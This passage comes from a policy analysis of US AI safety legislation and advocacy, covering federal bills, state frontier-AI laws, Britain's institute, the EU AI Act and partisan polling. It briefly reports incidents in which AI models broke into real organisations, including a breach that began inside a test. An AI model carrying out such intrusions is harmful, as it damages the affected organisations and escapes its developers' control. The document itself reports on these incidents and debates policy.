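|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (23 July) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require risk plans, incident reports and outside audits; let Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (23 July) | Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Require developers to keep the ability to shut systems down; let Homeland Security order a shutdown | In committee |
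| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September) | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists | Introduced in both chambers |
| American AI Security Act (10 November) | Josh Gottheimer (D), Mike Lawler (R) | Require a review by the NSA before a powerful model's release | In committee |

Obernolte's FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Biden used the same threshold for his reporting requirement. The bill goes further than Biden did. It would let the Commerce Department issue an emergency order restricting a model's development, release or use inside the company, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill had 11 co-sponsors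 by mid-November.

Gottheimer and Lawler's proposal would require much of what Trump's June order left voluntary. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before release, and the agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to test it for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. According to MeriTalk, a company could generally release the model only after acting on the NSA's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline.

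Some of this drafting is hasty. Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the bill might not have covered that breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill applies to systems already offered to customers and to incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

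The November midterm elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, though this includes people worried about electricity bills as well as people worried about catastrophe. Two weeks later, members launched a House caucus on AI safety, and seven of its 26 founders were Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

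The new majority improves the prospects for hearings much more than for laws. Every pending bill expires when the new Congress meets in January 2027 and must be reintroduced. Senate Democrats will still need four Republicans to end a filibuster. Trump can veto whatever passes, and his June order explicitly rejected compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate.

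Democrats may also be tempted to stop working with their Republican partners. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would not override stricter state laws, and Obernolte has not endorsed it. From January, she will no longer need his support to pass a bill in the House, but a bill without Republican authors will be harder to get through the Senate and past Trump.

### What this implies about 2023

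The later record supports Green-Lowe's belief that legislation becomes more feasible after a frightening event. In 2023, Hawley was one of the few Republicans who supported licensing. By November 2026, after models had broken into real organisations, Republicans were publicly backing shutdown powers and compulsory testing. The incidents seem to have mattered much more than anything advocates did in the meantime, so a better lobbying campaign in 2023 probably would not have produced a strong statute.

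Advocates' efforts in Congress were too small to prove that passing legislation was impossible. Nobody knows what a campaign several times the size of the Center for AI Policy's, with experienced Republican lobbyists, could have achieved. But long lists of co-sponsors don't show that success was likely either. Sponsoring a bill demands little of a legislator, and S. 4178 never got a vote despite having nine sponsors, including the majority leader.

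A modest bill to codify AISI was probably within reach in 2024, though even with an earlier start and more help it would more likely have failed than passed. That chance was still good enough to justify a serious attempt, which would have taken few resources and could have been made without interfering with work on the executive order. The same can't be said with any confidence of licensing or a compulsory power to block releases.

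### What the modest bill would have protected

Lutnick kept the institute open without a statute, so it did not need a statute's protection against closure. A statute would have protected its budget less, because an authorisation sets a maximum and appropriators can provide less. Even if Congress passes H.R. 9363, appropriators could keep the office at its usual $10 million, half of what the bill allows and a tenth of what Obernolte thinks it needs. The office's funding was still undecided in early December 2026. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* reported that Congress had not agreed on spending totals and faced a possible shutdown on 11 December. NIST has a statute and still lost many of its staff in 2025.

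S. 4178 would not have kept the institute independent either. Under Cantwell's version, the head of NIST would have appointed the director, who would have had no fixed term, so the White House could still have had Burns removed. The committee's version allowed the director to release aggregated, anonymised findings "as the Director considers appropriate", so it would have permitted the publication freeze of 2026.

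Stronger terms on tenure, publication and funding would have protected the institute much better, but each would have given Cruz and his allies another reason to object.

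## Comparison cases: American states, Britain and the European Union

While Congress failed to write AISI into law, legislators in California, New York and Illinois passed binding laws on frontier models. Britain, without a statute, built a much larger testing institute than the American one. The European Union gave its officials compulsory powers over models from every country. These cases come closest to showing what advocates could have won outside the White House.

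### California's second attempt

California's first attempt was more ambitious than anything Biden did. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, pay for yearly outside audits and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The state Senate approved an early version 32 to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of how people used them.

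Newsom then convened an expert working group, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to carry out the group's recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor". Its official sponsors included two groups concerned with AI safety, Encode and the Secure AI Project, according to the California Legislature (2025). The final votes were 29 to 8 in the Senate and 45 to 7 in the Assembly, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto. In his signing statement, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

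The table compares the vetoed bill with the three state laws that followed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | From 2028 |
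| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

To get a law passed, Wiener dropped the parts of SB 1047 that could have stopped a model's release. Under SB 53 a large developer must publish its safety framework, report on each new model and tell the state's emergency office about serious incidents. It can still release a model that its own tests show to be dangerous. Green-Lowe criticized Biden's reporting duty for the same gap. The fines are also small. SB 53's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to BillTrack50, the maximum penalty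 is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of such a developer's revenue.

SB 53 is still better than the reporting duty in Biden's executive order in two respects. Anyone can read what the companies publish, and no governor can repeal the law alone.

Leicht had expected SB 1047's opponents to be more effective the next time. They did not stop SB 53, which MultiState (2025) called a "spectacular comeback" for the previous year's biggest defeat in AI regulation. But Wiener had already dropped most of what they objected to, so their resistance did weaken the law California passed.

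How successful the state route looks depends heavily on the date chosen. When Trump took office in January 2025, advocates' work in California had produced no state law, and the federal institute looked like a much better use of their effort. By that October, California had a statute and the federal reporting duty no longer existed.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. She signed it on 19 December, according to JD Supra's *March 2026*.

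In both states, the legislature voted to stop dangerous releases and a Democratic governor refused. Advocates who worked at the state level still needed a governor's consent, and governors gave them less support than legislators did.

Illinois went further when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The state became the third to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill had passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to anintent (2026), a blog that credits the figures to NBC News. Annual audits begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal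 channel for safety complaints and give monthly updates to employees who use it. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

Illinois restored the audits that California had dropped, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. It probably helped that the new law was modelled on duties the companies already had to meet elsewhere. Advocates have so far done better by starting with a weak law and adding to it than by starting with a strong one.

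Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have created "essentially a national framework". Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that these states account for roughly 40% of the US AI market. Crowell & Moring's conclusion is fair for disclosure, because people anywhere can read a safety framework published for California. It is less convincing for testing, because none of the three laws gives officials access to a model before its release, whereas CAISI has such access through voluntary agreements.

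### Washington's campaign against state laws

A new governor cannot repeal a state statute alone, but Congress can override it through preemption. On 13 May 2025 a House committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. According to *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (Cantwell, 2025), the Senate's version, released on 5 June, required states to observe the ban in order to receive money from a federal broadband programme.

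Republicans had put the moratorium in a budget bill that Democrats could not filibuster. But many Republican governors and state attorneys general objected to it, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That margin overstates senators' enthusiasm for state regulation, because the outcome was clear by the time they voted and even Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, joined the majority.

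Republican lawmakers tried again in November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to include the proposal in the annual defence bill, but congressional leaders left it out. Trump then used his executive power, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Its text in the Federal Register calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 different ones.

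The order told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" laws and deny some broadband money to the states that had them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission were to look for federal rules that might override state ones. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. He told them to spare state laws on child safety, data centres and government purchasing, but made no exception for laws about catastrophic risk.

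None of this repealed a state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts the order with airline deregulation, where Congress displaced state rules, and concludes that creating the task force does not by itself change what companies must do. In MS NOW's *Justice Department launches "task force" to attack state regulation of AI*, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that without Congress the president had "no free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws or punish states for them.

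The order has also been slow to produce results. The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026, but the list of onerous laws, the funding conditions and the FTC's statement, all due on 11 March, were still missing in late April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). The FTC published a proposal for comment in July. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that states were still waiting at the end of September for guidance on how they could use the remaining broadband money, about $21 billion. Biden's agencies had met every deadline in his AI order, according to Buchanan.

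Colorado's 2024 AI law is the best candidate for a statute that the campaign brought down. It required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring and health care to guard against discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that the law compelled discrimination, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May, before any court had ruled. But Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), and legislators had already postponed it once.

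In August the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The department does not seem to have sued over any of the three frontier laws, although S&P Global reported that House Republicans asked the administration to add the RAISE Act to its list of targets.

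Private pressure may have had more effect than litigation. Axios reported that the White House called legislators in Republican states about bills it disliked. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill that would have required safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection, after the White House opposed it. He plans to bring it back next session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

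The total number of state laws shows only a small effect from federal pressure. States had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 a year earlier, but the number of states enacting them fell from 39 to 29. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, thinks federal pressure may have contributed, but found no clear sign that states with more broadband money at stake were more cautious. Ten of the states without a new law were also still in session. Legislators also moved towards child safety and data centres, two of the subjects Trump had said he would leave alone.

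The more serious threat to the frontier laws may come from members of Congress who want to regulate AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which succeeds a draft with a three-year preemption clause, would stop states from adding new duties in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The California, New York and Illinois laws mainly cover these subjects, although Trahan's revision would spare the stricter ones. On 22 November 2026, the bipartisan National Governors Association asked Congress to preserve state authority, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

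State AI laws have survived so far partly because Congress struggles to pass any AI legislation, which also left AISI without a statute. Advocates choosing where to work before 2025 could have expected this gridlock to protect state laws, though not with certainty, because a determined majority can attach preemption to a must-pass bill.

### Britain's institute

UK AISI suggests that an institution can survive a change of government without a statute. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up its predecessor, a taskforce with £100 million, in the spring of 2023 and turned it into an institute that November. Parliament passed no law to establish it. Labour won the general election in July 2024, and by December Leicht judged that the new government was mostly upholding the Conservatives' commitments on safety. Labour changed "safety" to "security" in the institute's name in February 2025,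 four months before Lutnick renamed its American counterpart.

By mid-2026 UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Developers' published reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Comparing these counts may be somewhat unfair to CAISI, which can give companies findings that they do not publish. But the funding gap is still large, and legal form does not explain it, since neither body has a statute.

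Part of the explanation is constitutional. A British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, so a prime minister who wants an institute can fund it, whereas an American president must ask a Congress that the other party may control. Britain also replaces far fewer officials when the government changes. A British statute would have added less protection than an American one, because a new government with a majority can repeal it fairly easily.

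The institute also started with enough money to recruit good researchers and quickly became useful to others in government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. The White House, by contrast, removed CAISI's chosen director within days. Leung's position gives the institute influence that a statute could not guarantee, but the institute could lose that influence under a prime minister who did not want her advice.

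British politics was also more favourable to the institute. Sunak did not launch it alongside a long order on civil rights and immigration, and no major party campaigned on abolishing it. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. The institute still had no regulatory powers two years later, so it had imposed no requirements that companies might complain about to ministers. Most of the models it tests are American, which probably also reduces domestic opposition.

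This makes Britain a weaker counterexample than it first appears. Labour succeeding the Conservatives resembles a Democrat succeeding a Republican who had founded an AI institute. The American institute faced a harder test, a president who had promised to undo his predecessor's AI policy, and it also survived, though with less influence. No British government has yet been elected on a promise to scrap UK AISI. Its history does show that an office can grow without a statute when the next government wants it, and that advocates had good reason to care about AISI's budget and reputation as well as its legal status.

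### The European Union

The European Union passed the most extensive AI legislation of these cases and took the longest. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and legislators added rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act came into force in August 2024. Duties for providers of those models began a year later, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

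The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, poses a systemic risk. The developer must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can now demand documents and access to the model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Biden's order contained no such powers. The Act's rules apply to American companies that offer their models in Europe.

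Other parts of the Act have been delayed. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as systems that help decide whom to hire. The date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for most such uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A statute protected those duties from sudden repeal, but legislators still delayed them after companies and governments complained.

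The EU AI Act did considerable political damage. Leicht argued in 2024 that it had used up much goodwill, remained very unpopular in the member states that matter most for AI, and left France's government determined to obstruct safety measures. Safety advocates had mainly wanted the rules on general-purpose models, but when the whole bill seemed likely to fail, they defended it alongside groups with much broader demands. Leicht expected that association to hurt them. Biden's executive order had similarly combined catastrophic risk with other causes.

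Two years later, the bundling looks less harmful in Europe than Leicht feared. The delays affected the rules for high-risk uses, while the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule. The effect of those powers will depend on how the Commission uses them, and by December 2026 it had held them for only four months. Leicht also doubted how far Europe's influence would reach as its role in AI declined. A company could respond to an unwelcome order by keeping a model out of Europe, which would protect Europeans from some dangers but not prevent an accident during training in California.

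### Advocates did not choose their routes at random

These cases are few, and in Britain and the European Union the executive and the legislature are related differently than in Washington. A bigger problem is that advocates went where they expected to win. They worked with the White House when it was sympathetic, and with California because Democrats dominate its legislature and the developers are based there. Success in California is weak evidence of what the same campaign could have done in Texas, and provides no direct evidence about Congress.

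Advocates had also already taken their main opportunity in California before 2025 by backing SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. More money might have helped change his mind, but the later record suggests a narrower bill would have helped more. MultiState counted only a dozen AI safety bills in nine states among the 1,102 AI bills it tracked in 2025, so advocates could probably have tried more states. But each additional bill would have needed a sponsor and people who understood that state's legislature, and advocates were already struggling to hire people with similar knowledge of Washington.

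The routes also influenced one another. SB 1047 and SB 53 used the computing threshold from Biden's order. UK AISI and its American counterpart tested models together in 2024. Newsom signed SB 53 after the federal duty had ended, so California could claim to be filling a gap. If Biden's order had survived, companies would have had a stronger argument that state rules were unnecessary, and Newsom might have vetoed SB 53 too.

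## Statements, polls and testimony: did the executive route turn Republicans against AI safety?

Losing the support of one of the two parties would harm AI safety advocates far more than losing one executive order. If working through Biden's White House taught Republicans to treat AI safety as a Democratic cause, it made every later proposal that needed Republican votes harder to pass. Green-Lowe argued that such a backlash was predictable, and Leicht wrote in early 2025 that the field had acquired a reputation as Biden-era regulation. If the order turned Republicans against AI safety, their support for AI rules should have fallen after October 2023, and they should have complained mainly about what Biden did.

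### Republicans before the order

*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports surveys by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center. From 2021 on, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI's growing use. In 2023, about 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats felt this way.

Most Republicans also wanted some regulation. In a May 2023 YouGov poll with the Economist, 73% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats said the government should regulate AI heavily or somewhat, rather than not at all. Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to a nuclear reactor and supported a new agency to regulate it, according to Morning Consult's *The AI Regulations Backed by Both Democrats and Republicans*. Half of Republican adults also supported such an agency. That September, the Vanderbilt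 Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023) described support for regulating the industry as "overwhelming" and bipartisan, based on a poll of 1,006 adults.

Local officials' support for regulation also rose significantly between 2022 and 2023, according to surveys compared in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). By 2023, a majority of Republican officials were in favour, although they remained less supportive than Democrats.

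But Republicans already doubted the government's ability to regulate AI before Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Kasperowicz's *Regulate AI?*, published by Fox News before the order, reported that 71% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats thought federal regulation of AI was important, but that Republicans were far less confident that the government could do it properly. The parties were further apart on particular uses of AI. AllSides' *Here's Where Republicans and Democrats Agree on Artificial Intelligence* cites 2022 Pew data in which 59% of Republicans, compared with 29% of Democrats, feared that the government would go too far in regulating driverless cars. Any explanation that starts with the order has to allow for this earlier partisan gap.

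### The promise to repeal

Trump attacked the order within weeks, promising at a rally in Iowa in December 2023 to cancel it "on Day One" and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Republican Party (2024) adopted the promise to cancel the order in its platform on 8 July 2024, saying that the order "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The platform said Republicans would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

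The platform's AI passage is two sentences long and comes between the passages on cryptocurrency and space travel. It does not mention catastrophic risk, model testing or AISI. None of the twenty promises at the front of the platform concerns AI, though one is to cut "costly and burdensome regulations" and cancel what the party called the electric vehicle mandate.

When Trump replaced Biden's policy in January 2025, his officials gave much the same reasons. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) said Biden's order imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control". Fortune (2025) linked the new policy's wording to Elon Musk's warnings about "woke AI".

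Republican leaders wanted to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, but their voters had not demanded it. Shortly after Biden signed the order, the AI Policy Institute's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations Support President Biden's executive order* reported that 64% of Republicans supported it. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so its figure deserves somewhat less weight. Ipsos' *There's strong bipartisan support for Biden's executive order on AI* did not measure support for the order as a whole, but found that more than 70% of each party favoured standards for testing whether AI systems are safe. By July 2024, after months of attacks from Trump, still only 43% of Republicans wanted to repeal the order, 20 points more than among Democrats, according to *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024), a poll of nearly 1,000 people.

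### What the critics objected to

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, came closest to Green-Lowe's argument. In the Washington Examiner's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, he called the Republican platform "an unsurprising backlash" to Biden's attempt to act alone and said the White House should not have tried to make AI law "by executive decree".

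In October 2024, Paul Winfree, a budget official in Trump's first term, objected to AISI on similar grounds in a National Review article, *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*. He complained that Congress had neither authorised nor funded the institute, and that the administration had diverted $10 million to it from a fund for modernising government technology. He was right about the authorisation, but he overlooked the money Congress had appropriated for the institute that March.

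Going through Congress would have removed the constitutional argument against the executive route, but at least one prominent critic would still have been opposed. When the coalition wrote to Congress asking for the missing authorisation, Winfree responded by urging Congress to refuse. He thought that large technology companies were choosing their own regulator and would use it to stifle competition.

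The order's passages on equity and civil rights drew the most partisan language, including the platform's phrase about left-wing ideas and Cruz's committee amendments. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation*, a conservative attack from April 2024, linked the order to Google's Gemini model, which it accused of an "anti-white ideology". AI safety advocates were exposed to the complaint because the White House had put their provisions in the same order.

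Business critics disliked the safety provisions themselves. TIME reported that in December 2023 the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz condemned attempts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D". The order's reporting threshold was measured in FLOPs, which are arithmetic operations. Carl Szabo of NetChoice told TIME that repeal would be good for innovators. Both men's objections would apply equally to a statute with the same threshold.

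The Federalist also criticized Paul Christiano, whom NIST had just named head of AI safety at AISI. It presented him as a leader of effective altruism, "the movement popularized by Sam Bankman-Fried", the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It alleged that Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, had met Biden after spending more than $50 million to elect him. Winfree also cited Christiano as an example of "apocalyptic thinking". He quoted Christiano as putting the chance of an AI takeover that kills most people at 10 to 20%, whereas The Federalist said Christiano had forecast a "50/50" chance of human extinction.

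Staying out of the executive branch would not have spared advocates this treatment. The Federalist devoted a long passage to a model law that the Center for AI Policy had written for Congress, and quoted its emergency powers as proof of authoritarian intent. It called the Center "Open Philanthropy-linked", although Open Philanthropy later turned down the Center's request for money. But the article claimed that Open Philanthropy's grantees were trying to impose the bill "by fiat" through appointments such as Christiano's. That accusation would have been harder to make if advocates had held fewer posts in Biden's administration.

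### Polls before and after

Voters' opinions offer a rough test of whether the order made AI regulation a partisan issue for ordinary Republicans. If it did, the gap between the parties' voters should have grown after October 2023. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a large survey from the middle of the 2024 campaign. Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the wording and results of a University of Massachusetts poll from the following spring, and the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* covers a more recent poll by the AI Policy Institute.

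| Date and sample | Position | Republicans | Democrats | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, US adults | Government should regulate AI heavily or somewhat | 73% | 79% | 6 | YouGov |
| 2023, US adults | Create a federal agency to regulate AI development | 50% | 65% | 15 | Morning Consult |
| 2023, before the order | Federal regulation is very or somewhat important | 71% | 82% | 11 | Kasperowicz |
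| August 2024, 5,410 adults | More worried that regulation will not go far enough than that it will go too far | 55% | 64% | 9 | McClain and colleagues |
| April 2025 | Government should strictly regulate AI | 54% | 66% | 12 | Voice of the People |
| June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Government should formally review the most advanced models before wide release | 64% | 76% | 12 | Fort Worth Star-Telegram |

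The partisan gap ran from 6 to 15 points before the order and from 9 to 12 points after it. The questions differ too much to establish a trend, since more people will accept "somewhat" than "strictly". But the polls show no dramatic partisan split, which would probably have appeared despite the differences in wording.

Pew asked a closer pair of questions in 2023 and 2024, but they covered different subjects. In August 2023, 39% of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats thought regulation would go too far, according to Governing. That question was about chatbots, as the summary of Pew Research Center's *Most Americans haven't used ChatGPT* shows, while the 2024 question was about AI in general.

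Confidence in the government to regulate AI changed much more. In 2024, 70% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 54% of Democrats. By February 2026 the figure had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. The simplest explanation is that people trust the government more when their own party runs it.

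The best polling evidence for a backlash is that Republicans became less worried about AI. The share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited fell nine points between 2023 and June 2025, to 50%, while the share of Democrats rose to 51%. But two surveys nearly two years apart can't show whether the executive order, the election or something else caused the change.

For *Support for AI Development* (2024), Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, has surveyed 11 Americans a day since 18 April 2024 on whether they support further development of AI. Republicans' average support overtook Democrats' in December 2024, a month after Trump's victory and more than a year after Biden's order. Jones suggests that partisans may warm to a powerful technology when their side controls the government. His respondents come from an online panel that isn't fully representative, and he started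 too late to catch an immediate reaction to the order. People can also support developing AI and still want safety tests. Even so, the timing fits a change of government much better than a delayed response to the 2023 order.

### Other possible causes

In the same month as Trump's Iowa rally, the technology investor Horowitz promised that his firm would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. According to TIME, Trump said on a podcast in June 2024 that the "tech guys" in California had given him $12 million. Fortune (2024) noted that Trump's running mate, JD Vance, had ties to Silicon Valley figures who wanted to limit AI regulation. Trump had promised repeal six months before the podcast, so the donations probably didn't create his position, though they may well have made it harder to abandon.

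The donors' influence is easier to see in May 2026, because no Democratic policy was involved. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that David Sacks attended briefings on Trump's draft testing order and reportedly indicated that he wouldn't oppose it. By the time he called Trump, he feared that a later administration could make the voluntary scheme compulsory, a fear he would have had about any president's order.

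SB 1047 helps test the backlash theory because it went through a legislature and still produced organised opponents. Its sponsor introduced it two months after Trump's promise in Iowa, so it can't have caused the promise. But it shows that investors and developers would fight safety rules even without White House involvement. It is weaker evidence about Republicans, who had little power over a bill in California. A federal bill with Republican authors might have divided the parties differently.

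By late 2025, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025) described AI policy as polarising between "accelerationist" and "safetyist" camps, citing campaign spending and SB 53, another state bill, as examples. By this account, the hostility had spread well beyond Biden's order and did not divide neatly along party lines.

The collapse of FTX looks like a minor cause of Republican opposition to AI safety. It happened in November 2022, almost a year before the order, and most Republicans still favoured AI regulation in the polls of 2023. Critics used the scandal against advocates they already opposed, as when The Federalist used Bankman-Fried's name to discredit Christiano. Neither the platform nor the White House's explanation of the repeal mentions Bankman-Fried.

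Trump's habit of undoing Biden's work explains the revocation itself very well. He revoked the AI order along with dozens of others, and the Republican platform promised to reverse Democratic policy on energy, vehicles, cryptocurrency and much else. Green-Lowe attributed the Republican opposition mostly to a dislike of regulation and a wish to reject Biden publicly.

Republicans' wish to reject Biden fits the theory that the executive route did the damage. If they were going to oppose anything with Biden's name on it, attaching his name to AI safety was a mistake whatever the order contained. The mistake was limited, because this kind of opposition is aimed at the order and can end when the name changes. Lutnick, for example, kept AISI after renaming it. Dislike of regulation is a competing explanation, since advocates would have faced it in Congress too.

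### Trump's allies ask for mandatory testing

In May 2026 Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and more than 60 other Trump allies asked the president to require testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier models before release. Their letter, organised by the conservative group Humans First, compared powerful AI to nuclear systems and aviation and warned about bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The requirements they requested went well beyond anything in Biden's order.

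The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the groups wanted Trump to impose this oversight by executive order. People on the right who distrusted AI companies evidently had no fixed objection to governing by executive order. Thierer's complaint may be sincere, but not everyone in the coalition shared it once a Republican was president.

The letter was not a purely spontaneous conservative demand, since one signatory, Jason Van Beek, worked for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group. About three dozen signatories were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*. Bannon had spent more than a year warning about lost jobs, and the letter attacked "unelected elites" who experiment on the public. Many signatories probably reached the same policy as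 AI safety advocates for quite different reasons. The prevailing view in the White House was still against them.

Polls that spring suggested they spoke for many Republican voters. Only 13% of 2024 Trump voters wanted the government to stay out of regulating AI, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). About three in four favoured either strict rules or broad principles, a category loose enough to include people who want very little regulation. In the Future of Life Institute's own poll, which Kahn cites, 79% of Republicans supported government testing before release, and 87% supported a power to block models that threaten national security.

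Some Republican officials were also willing to go further than Trump. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a review system for AI like the Food and Drug Administration's for new medicines, and Susie Wiles publicly rebuked him. In June, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana praised Trump's testing order and asked the administration to prepare for AI that can improve itself without human help, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026).

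All of this came after Mythos, so it can't show that Republicans had been equally open in 2024. There may have been a real backlash that faded once models became frightening. The evidence from before Mythos is thinner, but it also suggests that Republicans were open to AI safety. It consists mainly of the AISI bill's four Republican sponsors in 2024 and Green-Lowe's report that Republican staff were not hostile in 2025.

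### Separating cause from coincidence

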